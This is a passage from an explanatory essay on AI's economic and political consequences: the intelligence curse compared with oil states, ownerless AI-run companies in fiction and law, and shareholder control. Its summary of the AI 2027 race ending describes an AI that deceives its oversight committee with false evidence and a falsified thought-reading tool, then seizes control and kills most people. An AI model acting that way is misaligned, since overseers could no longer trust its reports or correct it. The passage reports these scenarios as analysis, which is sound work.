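Taxing AI profits and paying the money to households would address a demand slump directly, since households would spend much of it. In Citrini Research's scenario, this fails for political reasons and because tax receipts fall just as more people need help. A government could avoid part of the fall in receipts by shifting taxes from wages to AI before the layoffs, though companies might then move their profits abroad.

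Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution would replace one danger with another, because people would depend on payments from a government that may no longer need their taxes. Countries that give up some of AI's benefits to protect their citizens could also fall behind those that don't. The researchers therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and say success depends on international coordination.

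Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a scenario in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions, so redistributing the gains may no longer be possible. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but severe outcome, and thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### Will new jobs appear?

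Machines have replaced workers before, and the economy has found other work for people. McGrann cites the economist David Autor's finding that about 60% of today's jobs didn't exist in 1940. He also cites Carl Benedikt Frey's work on the Industrial Revolution, when displaced workers' wages and employment took about seventy years to recover. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, while AI may do the complex ones too. The memo makes the same point about displaced programmers, who can't become managers of AI if AI already manages itself.

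McGrann also reports evidence that fits poorly with his own story. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, estimated that companies could profitably automate only 4.6% of tasks, and that AI would add 0.66% to productivity over a decade. More than 90% of firms surveyed in 2025 saw no measurable effect from AI on employment or productivity. The estimate and the survey both predate the agents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to the next few years, but they show that mass replacement had not started by then. McGrann replies that mediocre AI can still do damage if executives dismiss people to please investors. When Jack Dorsey's company Block laid off nearly half its staff, its shares rose 25% in after-hours trading.

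### How gradual is gradual?

Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual" to mean that the process requires no single leap in AI or coordinated takeover. They don't claim it will be slow enough for people to notice and respond, and they expect AI to develop faster than regulators can adapt.

Critch's 2021 estimate covered this whole century. In 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade.

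Frey's seventy years would give several generations of voters time to change the law. Critch's schedule would leave voters about ten years, and in the Citrini memo unemployment reaches 10% two years after the first layoffs.

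## The comparison with oil states

Some governments already depend little on their people's work because their revenue comes mainly from oil or minerals. Political scientists call them rentier states, after "rent", the income from owning something scarce. Countries rich in natural resources often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

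One explanation is that the government loses its financial reason to invest in people. Suppose a school costs $1 million and adds $5 million to its pupils' lifetime earnings. A government that taxes income at 30% gets $1.5 million back, so the school pays for itself. A government that lives on oil and taxes nobody gets nothing back. Its leaders may still build the school out of kindness or fear of a revolt, but their revenue doesn't depend on it, because a few workers are enough to get the oil to a port.

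In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI able to replace workers would put every government and large company in a position similar to that of oil states. They call the loss of incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse, and they say it begins when a company stops hiring people.

### Replacing staff from the bottom up

In their example, a laboratory releases an AI system in 2030 that does any junior employee's task 20% faster and 10% better. It costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee, which implies that the employee costs at least $50,000. Laptops also made analysts more productive, but companies still needed analysts to use them.

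Most companies don't dismiss everyone at once, because the early systems have faults and layoffs look bad. They hire fewer beginners instead. Suppose an office firm has 100 people in its lowest grade, and each year 35% of them are promoted or leave. If it stops hiring, only 27 are left after three years, without the firm dismissing anybody. A recession or a poor quarter then gives it a reason to lay off the rest. As the systems improve, they take over the middle grades and then senior management. Only the top executives remain, since they are the ones deciding, though in a few firms the board eventually replaces them too.

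Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement". They describe the last step as their most speculative, and think long-range planning, taste and local knowledge might give human chief executives an advantage for years. Their order differs from the valve distributor's because they write about office work. Drago's *AGI and the Corporate Pyramid* puts firms with more than 500 employees first, while government staff are harder to dismiss. Companies would therefore stop needing people before governments did.

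A company that stops hiring beginners also stops training its future senior staff. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted by the business school IMD, asks where senior people will come from if AI does the routine work that juniors used to learn from. Some employers are hiring more beginners instead. According to IMD, Dropbox is increasing its intake of interns and graduates by 25% because they are familiar with AI.

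The shortage could matter a good deal if people are still needed to check AI's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it. Human checking then limits growth, and companies that skip it drift towards a "Hollow Economy" of counterfeit value. If they are right, companies keep a reason to train experts who can tell a good valve from a bad one. That would weaken the intelligence curse for those experts, but much less for everybody else.

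### From the company to the state

Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisation's hold on power. Silicon Valley companies gave programmers free meals and laundry because programmers could leave for a rival. A government builds schools partly because educated people pay more tax. Once AI earns the money, both reasons weaken.

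Drago and Laine accept the usual reply that people will always want human teachers, but argue that wanting a teacher is different from being able to pay for one. If parents have no income and the state gains nothing from educated children, nobody with money has a reason to fund the school. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think a government that taxed AI companies to support its people could fall behind governments that didn't.

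They also offer a warning sign, a state budget that looks more like an oil state's than a typical rich country's. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

But Norway and Congo score almost the same on this measure. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person, while an estimated 73.5% of Congolese lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The World Bank, which Drago and Laine quote, attributes Congo's poverty to conflict, political upheaval and authoritarian rule. Even if the measure shows that a government has less need of its people, it can't predict how the government will treat them.

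Labour's share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to track, is also hard to read. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives a result for competitive economies in which the labour share that makes wages highest depends only on how much capital there is per worker. A textbook model shows how this can happen. If k is capital per worker and s is labour's share of output, the wage is

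w = s × k^(1 − s)

A smaller s gives workers a smaller share of a larger output. With k = 10, cutting labour's share from 60% to 43% raises the wage by about 6%, but cutting it to 20% leaves the wage 16% below its starting level. The paper estimates that labour's share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve industrialised economies it covers, so some automation would raise pay there. This result assumes competition, so it may not hold if labour's share falls because a few companies can charge what they like, which is the situation Drago and Laine fear.

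### Oil and AI, link by link

| Link | Oil state | Country that lives on AI | How well the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of revenue | Oil sales | Taxes on AI companies and on companies that use AI | Fairly well, though oil runs out and AI keeps improving |
| Who controls it | Often the ruler or a small circle | A few private companies that compete | Poorly, unless one company or the state takes over |
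| Need for labour | A few workers at wells and ports | Almost none once robots can do physical work | Well, and AI goes further |
| Need for soldiers and officials | High | Low, if AI can police and administer | Poorly, and the difference makes AI more dangerous |
| Outside buyers | Foreign countries with human customers | Foreign countries at first, then perhaps only other automated economies | Well at first, then poorly |

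AI could be much worse than oil because it could remove a ruler's need for soldiers and officials. An oil-rich ruler still pays police, soldiers and clerks, who have relatives among the people they govern and can refuse an order. This gives them the same informal veto as the distributor's warehouse staff. AI could take over these jobs, detect plots early and put down an uprising with drones.

Drago and Laine find a precedent in *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 study by McInnes and colleagues of how technology shapes states. Bronze was scarce, so power belonged to a small elite of warriors who rode chariots and carried bronze weapons. Iron later armed a large part of the population, mass infantry replaced the elite, and economic inequality fell. Cheap drones could also spread power if ordinary people controlled some of them, or concentrate it if only governments had the software to run them.

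AI could concentrate control of revenue less than oil does. A good oil field can pay its owner for decades, but an AI model loses much of its value when a rival releases a better or cheaper one. A laboratory therefore has to spend heavily to stay ahead, and competition may pass much of the gain to its customers. Those customers would not benefit equally. Drago and Laine point out that a system costing $20,000 a year could be cheap for a company replacing an employee but too expensive for the employee. Competition could also weaken, because the cost of training and running AI has already made capital more concentrated, according to *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026).

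Another difference is that many oil states were poor and had few public services when the oil money arrived. A rich European democracy would have to close schools and cut pensions that voters already have, which is harder than never providing them.

Unlike oil states, which own their wells, most countries wouldn't own the AI that runs their companies. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose AI belongs partly to a foreign owner, who can reinvest the profits there or take them home as goods. The size of the outflow is an assumption, and the model has no exchange rate, so it gives a range of results instead of a forecast. If the distributor's country rents its AI from an American laboratory, its government resembles that of an oil importer. It loses income tax when the buyers and drivers lose their jobs, and much of the profit it might tax instead is abroad.

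In the same model, the fall in labour's share depends on whether new work appears for people, but Drago and Laine expect little new work to last.

### What oil did to governments

The intelligence curse is more convincing if oil changes how governments behave, and researchers disagree about whether it does. The political scientist Michael Ross compared many countries over the same decades and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed individual countries over a much longer period and found no long-run tendency for them to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals.

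Both results can be true of the same countries. Suppose one country scores 3 out of 10 for democracy both before and after it finds oil, while a neighbour without oil scores 8 throughout. Comparing the two suggests that oil lowers the score by five points. Following the first country over time shows no drop, because it was already undemocratic before it found oil. But comparisons over time can miss a recent effect if they average over a long period.

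Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen argued that oil's harmful effect appeared after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income that foreign companies had previously kept. If they are right, the danger depends on whether the government itself holds the money. A state that only taxes competing AI companies would then be in less danger than one that owned the leading laboratory.

Governments with similar oil income also treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had natural resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each of them from then on. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. (The passage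 calls the first figure child mortality and the second infant mortality, so the comparison is slightly loose.)

Eibl and Hertog expect rulers with oil to enrich a small circle unless something threatens them, and a credible threat of revolt can push them to build a welfare state. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from the intelligence curse. A ruler who gives in can go back to repression later, and AI surveillance could remove the threat. They conclude that autocracies with AI able to replace workers would succumb to the curse, and that democracy is probably necessary to escape it.

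### Institutions that came before the money

Norway is Drago and Laine's main example of a country that escaped the resource curse. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Its oil fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

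Botswana is the usual African example of a country that has managed resource wealth well. Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors credit its success with diamonds partly to older institutions, including public assemblies where people could criticise their chiefs. Botswana was very poor at independence, so a country doesn't have to be rich already to use resource money well.

These cases are encouraging for established democracies, but they involve governments that depend only partly on oil. Norway's government gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources. It still needs nurses, soldiers and taxpayers, who can strike, refuse or vote. There is no example of good institutions surviving once a government needs almost none of its people.

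Fortune (2026) reports a related worry from Acemoglu's new book. In his account, liberal democracy depended on more than elections and rights, and "shared prosperity" was the main promise that held it together. If AI ends that promise, voters may lose faith in the institutions they would need to share out AI's profits.

### The proposed remedies

Oil states can escape the resource curse by building institutions that people trust with the money, or by developing other industries that need workers. Saudi Arabia is trying the second because its oil will lose value one day. AI won't run out, so Drago and Laine expect governments to have much less reason to diversify, and they want people to act before AI causes a similar curse. They group their proposals under three verbs: avert, diffuse and democratise.

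Governments would pay for defences against catastrophes, such as screening DNA orders for dangerous pathogens and using AI to rewrite insecure software. Drago and Laine fear that after a disaster, governments would put all advanced AI under one authority, which would then control most of the economy. Their view conflicts with proposals for a single national AI project.

To diffuse AI, companies would first build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. Later, each person would have AI agents that closely match her judgement and earn money for her, and the state would tax her income as it does now. The distributor's former buyer might then live on what her agent earns by choosing valves for several firms. This would work only if her agent had knowledge that the firms' own agents lacked.

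Countries would democratise institutions by tightening rules on campaign money and corruption, and by speeding up courts and legislatures to keep pace with governments using AI. A public fund could own shares in highly automated companies and pay citizens a set part of the proceeds. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on boards or serving as top executives. This ban would rule out BCG's AI chief executive and the last step of Drago and Laine's own pyramid, though a human executive could still approve whatever the AI recommended.

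Drago and Laine's plan depends on at least a few years in which people working with AI outperform AI alone, and they admit that tools for workers are a temporary fix. In 2025 they relied on METR's older seven-month doubling time for coding tasks, under which AI would need almost seven years to reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability. That is about twelve doublings, which would take only about four years if each took four months. They did expect vague tasks that need a lot of context to take longer than coding.

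Drago also has a stake in the remedies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), he co-founded Workshop Labs, an AI company that emphasises privacy.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *The Intelligence Curse* complained that the essays avoid mentioning human extinction. Drago and Laine replied that their case for alignment and stronger defences depends only on there being catastrophic risks. The omission matters more for their advice to spread AI widely. They argue that a rogue system would be less able to take over a world full of other capable systems, unless it could improve itself extremely fast. A reader who expects the laboratories' research loop to produce improvement that fast may reject the advice but accept everything they say about incentives.

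*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes adding separate juries of randomly chosen citizens for AI safety, the economic transition and rights, and a further jury to settle conflicts between them. Random selection could make the juries harder to lobby than a parliament, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could ignore the juries.

*Position* (2026), which argues for a "token tax" on AI use, treats timing as the main problem and calls for legislation before governments lose all incentive to pass it. The paper overstates the comparison with oil when it claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths. Its point about timing doesn't depend on that claim. A token tax passed while most people still work would bring in new revenue, but voters would still have to make sure that the government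 spent the money on them.

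## Companies that own themselves, in fiction and in law

Drago and Laine want to ban AI systems from owning shares. The ban would stop software from becoming a company's owner, but a company could also have no owner at all. Novelists have described several ways this could happen, and since 2014 legal scholars have argued over whether American law already allows it.

### The factories that kept delivering

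Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in November 1955. During a world war, engineers set up a network of hardened automatic factories that decide what food and goods people need, make them and deliver them by truck. When the story opens, people can no longer give the factories orders. The factories keep delivering, and they use up the raw materials that the survivors need to start producing for themselves.

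The survivors can't stop the factory by refusing its goods, as customers normally could. When they destroy a delivery, the truck radios its factory and unloads an identical one. They then pretend to be disgusted by the milk and receive a checklist for complaints. In a blank space they write that the product is "thoroughly pizzled", a meaningless phrase. The factory sends a humanoid machine to investigate. It can talk and collect facts about bad milk, but it has no grasp of concepts, so it can't consider whether the deliveries should stop.

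The survivors finally provoke neighbouring factories into a war over scarce materials. In the ruins of one factory, they find a hidden level still working and sending out metal seeds that will grow into miniature factories.

The fan site Philip K. Dick Fans quotes Dick's 1976 remark that fully automated factories might begin to show the survival instinct of living things. A factory might act this way without an instinct, though, because anyone designing one to supply a country under bombardment would want it to replace lost loads and rebuild itself elsewhere. Those abilities also defeat attempts by the people it supplies to stop it.

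### The designer who died

In Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006), a program secretly takes control of hundreds of companies that already have owners. Matthew Sobol, a game designer dying of brain cancer, writes the program, and it starts running after his obituary appears. It uses the companies' money and computers to recruit people and build driverless vehicles, some of them weapons. Its recruits include an identity thief, a reporter who has lost her job and a convicted killer whom it gets out of prison.

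People still do much of the work, so these companies can reach Stage 6 without passing through Stage 4. The shareholders still hold the same certificates but can't enforce them against the program.

The police can't arrest the person in charge because Sobol is dead, and nobody can simply unplug the program because it runs on so many computers. It can also destroy the companies it has infected. To protect them, the US government goes along with the story that a detective invented the whole affair, and sentences him to death although officials know he is innocent. In the sequel, *Freedom™* (2010), many companies have surrendered, some for fear of being destroyed. Owners who want the program gone would have to risk their company to remove it.

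### Sixteen thousand companies

In *Accelerando*, Stross (2005) imagines companies that own one another. The inventor Manfred Macx has set up more than 16,000 of them, whose rules are computer programs. Each has three other companies as its directors and is a director of three more. When his wife's divorce lawyer asks whether he is a director of one, Macx replies that its president, secretary and chair are three other companies, which own all its shares equally. The lawyer could ask the same question about those three, then about their nine directors, and so on. After nine rounds, he could have gone through the whole network (3^9 is 19,683) without finding a person.

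The lawyer's side responds by automating its lawsuits. A new one appears on the network every 16 seconds, or 5,400 a day, and some claim wrongful dismissal by companies that have no employees. Macx calculates that a week of this would saturate every court in the United States.

The network does have a human owner, though a well-hidden one. Macx sells control of the company at its root to a venture capital firm that belongs, through a shell company, to the Italian Communist Party's pension trust. He gives his share of the profits to his wife Pamela. She becomes the main shareholder of companies that hold a huge archive of recorded music, worth more than $1 billion on paper, but she "doesn't control anything". The companies grant a free licence to anyone who asks, so there may never be any profits. They also swap the rights to each song every 50 milliseconds, so a court order against the company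 that owned a song would be out of date before anyone could read it.

Macx expects that anyone who builds a working AI, or copies a human mind into a computer, will need a way to defend it against legal threats. The network's larger purpose is to be a first attempt at such a defense. A former Italian minister, Gianni Vittoria, approves of companies that need no people but warns Macx that they must not direct what people do, because that would enslave people to a machine. Macx answers that the market is already such a machine.

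Decades later in the novel, people can no longer take part in the economy. Marszalski (2021), in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, explains that a set of algorithms called Economics 2.0 has made capitalism obsolete. People can't retrain for it, and anyone who adds the extensions needed to take full advantage of it stops being a conscious person and becomes a record of bids and requests. Crooked Timber's *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian Fragments* (2009) quotes the novel's description of a system that "eats the original conscious instigators". Travellers who return from a long space voyage find they are bankrupt, and automated bailiffs come to repossess one of them. She later runs for office on a plan to escape but loses.

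The forum post *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* presents the novel as a detailed version of a future in which a balance of power keeps something like a regular economy running, although the post calls such a future unlikely. The novelist takes a darker view, writing that most of humanity is wiped out in the background of the book and comparing people to the dodo.

### What the forecasts leave out

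In most of the forecasts, the danger is an AI system with the wrong goals or competition between companies. For most of "Autofac", the problem is that the factories still carry out the purpose their builders gave them, for a war that has ended. Suppose the founder of the valve distributor wrote into its rules that it must keep every boiler in the region supplied, and the region then switched to heat pumps. Directors would change the rules or close the firm, but without them it would keep stocking valves until its money ran out.

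Lawyers have dealt with outdated purposes for centuries. If a charitable trust's purpose becomes impossible to carry out, a court can redirect the money to a similar purpose under a rule called *cy-près*. But someone has to bring the case, and the court relies on human trustees to carry out its order.

In all three stories, somebody also deliberately made the system hard to stop. The engineers were protecting their factories from an enemy, Sobol his program from the police, and Macx his companies from lawyers. In Cotton-Barratt's history and Critch's production web, people mostly give up control because checking is slow and expensive. Requiring directors to keep checking would help with such neglect, but not with a founder who wants nobody to be able to interfere.

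"Autofac" also weakens the idea that customers can discipline a company by refusing to buy. Dick's factories don't charge, so a boycott takes no revenue from them. A real company needs sales to pay its suppliers, so this danger is remote before Stage 5. But a company with enough money to operate without sales could ignore its customers much earlier.

### Bayern's company with no members

Many organisations have no owners. A charity, for example, is run by trustees or directors, who are people. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law might let a business operate without owners or people in charge.

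His argument uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form of business whose owners are called members. State law supplies standard rules for running an LLC, but the members can replace most of them in a contract called the operating agreement. If the valve distributor were an LLC, the steps would be:

1. The founder becomes its only member and transfers the warehouse, stock and bank balance to it.
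2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
3. The agreement also provides that the company will continue if it has no members.
4. She withdraws.

The argument depends on the third step. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted in some form, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. The act also lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and Bayern argued that the 90-day rule isn't on the list. If he is right, the company survives the founder's departure and can own property, sign contracts and sue, with the program making every decision.

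The program would own nothing and would not be a legal person, so the arrangement avoids the obstacle Lukic and colleagues identified, that no country recognises AI as one. Legally, the company would be an ordinary one, and the program's choices would count as the company's.

### Would a court accept it?

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, objected in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would not read the statutes this way, because no legislature meant to create companies without people. The operating agreement is also a problem because it is a contract among members, and once the last member leaves, it's unclear whose contract it is. Bayern defended his reading in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), but his case rests on the wording of statutes, and he could cite no court that had accepted it.

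The answer also depends on the state. In Delaware, where many large American companies register, an LLC that loses its last member can continue only if somebody becomes a new one. But a member can be another company, so a founder could set up two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and withdraw from both. Each would still have a member, and a lawyer looking for the owner would be led from one LLC to the other and back again, as in Macx's network.

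Practical obstacles may matter more than legal ones. An LLC must keep a registered agent (a person or firm that accepts legal papers for it), and in most states it must file regular reports and pay fees, or the state can dissolve it. A program could pay a commercial agent to do this. Banking is harder, because an American bank must identify at least one individual who controls a company before opening its first account. A company that held only cryptocurrency could avoid banks, but many suppliers and landlords would not deal with it.

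### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) but expected companies controlled only by algorithms to do best in crime, terrorism and other harmful business, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. A manager who sells dangerous valves risks prison, while if a program sells them, a court can take the company's money but there is nobody in charge to punish.

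LoPucki thought governments would struggle to prevent this. He argued that an algorithm can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and that a company can quickly move to a place with looser rules. Governments that compete for company registrations have little reason to be strict. American states also don't know who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which ones have no human in charge. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a federal duty to report the people who ultimately own or control them, which left less information about who is in charge.

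One weakness in his argument about crime is that a criminal program could use stolen identities and cryptocurrency without registering a company, and registering one would put its name on a public list. The company form is more useful to a program that does mostly legal business, such as renting a warehouse. The distributor could sell good valves for years before a stuck one led anyone to ask who controlled it.

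### The law in 2026

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that the author of a copyrighted work must be human. The case concerned a picture that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler said his AI system had made by itself. One of the court's reasons was that copyright belongs first to the author, and a machine can't own property.

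These rules apply to software that claims rights in its own name. Under Bayern's arrangement the company claims the rights, so it could survive even if a court enforced every rule. Drago and Laine's ban on AI owning shares has the same gap, but their ban on AI as a top executive would do more, because a human would have to take the post. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would similarly bar AI from serving as a company's director, officer or manager, and would also bar it from owning property.

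States could close the gap more directly by requiring every company to have at least one living person responsible for it. That would make Stage 6 unlawful, but the person might know as little about the company as Cotton-Barratt's human officers do.

### Code that already holds money

The software-run DAOs in the fast version of Critch's story have real counterparts. Real DAOs usually hold cryptocurrency in smart contracts, which are programs on a shared public ledger that move money when certain conditions are met. People who hold the organisation's tokens vote on what it does. Since most DAOs have human members, they are better evidence of what happens when code controls the money than of how companies would work without people.

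The best-known was The DAO, which raised about $150 million from investors in 2016. Because of a flaw in its code, it paid withdrawals before reducing the investor's balance. An attacker's program responded to each payment by requesting another before the balance changed, and withdrew cryptocurrency worth more than $50 million. A built-in delay stopped the attacker from spending it immediately, and most of the people running the Ethereum ledger agreed to rewrite the record so that investors could get their money back. Some refused and kept the original record going as a separate currency.

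In April 2022 an attacker took the reserves of another project, Beanstalk, by following its voting rules. In a single transaction, he borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, used it to get more than two-thirds of the votes, approved a day-old proposal to transfer the reserves to himself, and repaid the loan. A human treasurer would have questioned why a stranger suddenly controlled the vote. Beanstalk lost about $180 million.

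Courts have applied the law to DAOs even when nobody is in charge. In 2023 a federal court in California treated Ooki DAO, which offered illegal trading, as a "person" that a regulator could sue. Nobody defended it in court, and the judge fined it about $640,000 and ordered its website shut down. In 2024 another judge in the same district let an investor's claim go ahead on the theory that the large investors in Lido DAO were partners in a business. Partners can be personally liable for a business's debts, so people who avoid forming a company may end up with more liability than shareholders.

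Wyoming law lets DAOs avoid that problem, but only under conditions that neither Dick's factories nor Sobol's program would meet. Under a 2021 law, code can manage an LLC only if people can update the code, and the LLC dissolves if it does nothing for a year. A separate form for non-profit DAOs, created in 2024, requires at least 100 members.

Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, comes closest to having no owner. Its developers gave up the power to change or switch off its main contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The sanctions law covers property, and the court held that contracts nobody can own or control are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March,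 and the contracts had kept working throughout. Prosecutors could still pursue the people who built the service, and in August 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

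## Whether human shareholders keep control

Most companies in these stories still have human shareholders when AI takes over the work. Their control depends on a claim to the profits, the right to elect directors, and a court that will enforce both. Any of these can fail while the others still seem to work.

### How each can fail alone

Suppose the valve distributor has reached Stage 4. It pays dividends every quarter, and a judge would uphold any resolution the shareholders passed. But the shareholders know only what the directors read in an AI's monthly report, so they have no grounds for passing one. Like Critch's boards, they can still vote but no longer have control. Investors sometimes give up the vote formally too. When Snap, the maker of Snapchat, went public in 2017, the shares it sold carried no votes.

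Or suppose the directors understand the business, but the distributor can't operate without one supplier's AI. The distributor earns $2 million a year before paying for the software, and the supplier raises its fee to $2 million a year. The shareholders can still elect a new board and sue over any breach of contract, but there is no profit left to pay them.

In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, shareholders are richer than ever by late 2029, with the Dow Jones share index above one million, but no court could force the AIs to pay them. Leaders and managers only appear to be in charge, and everyone knows that the AIs could overpower people at any time.

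### How the stories end

| Ending | Who runs the companies | Owners' profits | Owners' vote | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Em* | Ems | People live on them | Plays little part | Hold |
| Critch's production web | Software, under boards that no longer understand it | Go into more production | Kept on paper | Can't keep up |
| Gradual disempowerment, relative | AI | Kept | Has little influence | Hold |
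| Gradual disempowerment, absolute | AI | Too small to buy necessities | Has no influence | May hold without helping |
| *AI 2027*, race | One AI system, Consensus-1 | Enormous until mid-2030 | A charade | Fail before most people notice |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | AIs under a committee of 10 to 20 people | Enormous for AI investors | Doesn't reach the AIs | Hold if the committee allows it |
| *Looking back from 2041* | AI, under human boards that the law requires | Kept | Kept, though directors rely on AI | Hold |
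| One-person company | One owner with rented AI | Hers until rivals copy her | Hers alone | Hold |

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins the Oversight Committee's trust with false evidence, including a tool for reading its thoughts that is accurate in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5 means no harm. By mid-2028 Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's computing power. It still asks permission for major decisions, and people almost always give it.

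In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1. The public believes it will serve both countries, but it serves the AIs that designed it. Early investors in the robot factories are trillionaires by then, so governments readily accept more factories. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 treats the remaining people as an obstacle and kills almost all of them, so the owners lose everything within about a year of their best returns.

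In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain eventually shuts off Agent-4 and builds models whose reasoning people can follow. To stay ahead of China, the President uses an emergency production law to close the AI projects of five American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders accept token payments, and in return they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new leadership structure. *AI 2027* doesn't mention the rivals' shareholders, but a token payment would be worth far less than the computers. The rivals' managers would have traded their companies' main asset for a share of power.

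In *AI 2027*, the enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Orders it formally approves outrank those of any project leader, and only the full committee can change the document that sets out how the AIs should behave. OpenBrain's owners do very well, with the company worth $10 trillion by early 2028, and by 2029 people with the right AI investments have become billionaires and trillionaires. But even the richest of them rank below the few people who control the AIs, and shareholders have no part in choosing those few.

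### The case that owners keep control

Hanson thinks people should care less about whether AIs share their values than about whether AIs obey the law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (Overcoming Bias), he compares living among much more capable robots to retiring abroad. A retiree can live among locals who don't share her values as long as they leave her savings alone. He argues that if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to people, people's "retirement income" could buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world.

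Hanson points out in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on Overcoming Bias, that interest rates have long been high, so modest savings and secure property rights could keep many descendants alive. At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 left untouched would grow to about $17 million in 200 years.

He accepts that richer neighbours could outbid people for things in fixed supply, such as homes with a sea view. Neighbours with different tastes would compete less for them, so by his reasoning people might do better among AIs with strange preferences than among AIs with human ones. But a company could still want a seaside plot for a data centre, because seawater is useful for cooling.

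Hanson's argument works only if AIs have some reason to live under the same laws as people. In *The case for AI property rights*, the writer Guive Assadi proposes giving them one by letting them own property. He argues that AIs that relied on property law would hesitate to rob people, for fear of being robbed next.

Others who favour property rights for AI, such as Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, assume that AIs will still want to hire people for jobs like maintaining data centres. Assadi told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that his version works even if people have nothing to sell and live entirely on what they own, because seizing their assets might disrupt capital markets for everyone, including the AIs. Drago and Laine propose the opposite, a ban on AI systems owning anything.

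Another part of the case is that ownership would be worth more after AGI, as Laine, writing as L Rudolf L (2024), argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Today it is hard to buy talent. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but it fell far behind. The best engineers are rare, hard to recognise and often committed to a particular mission. Copying skilled workers, as Patel's firms do, would remove that obstacle for anyone who could pay for the computing.

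Laine meant this as a warning that people who start without capital could no longer overtake those who have it, and that the current owners of capital might stay on top permanently.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel explain why capital's income would grow. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that the rich get steadily richer, because they save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a wasteful heir interrupts them. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Until now, capital has needed workers, so extra capital earned less and raised the wages of the people who used it. For example, a third hammer is little use to a person with two hands.

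They compare the owners of capital to a small group that owns every oasis in a desert. Each owner gains by digging another oasis, but if they all dig, water gets so cheap that they earn less in total. If twice as much water sells at a 60% lower price, their income falls by 20%. Robots that don't need workers would stay useful as their number grew. If twice as many robots earned 10% less each, their owners' income would rise by 80%.

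Capital has historically received 20% to 40% of income in developed countries, and Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100% under full automation. Trammell reports in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that the standard models of automation give the same result. If machines can do everything people do and outnumber them, the machines' owners collect more income than workers do, just as everyone outside Italy together earns more than the Italians.

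### The case against

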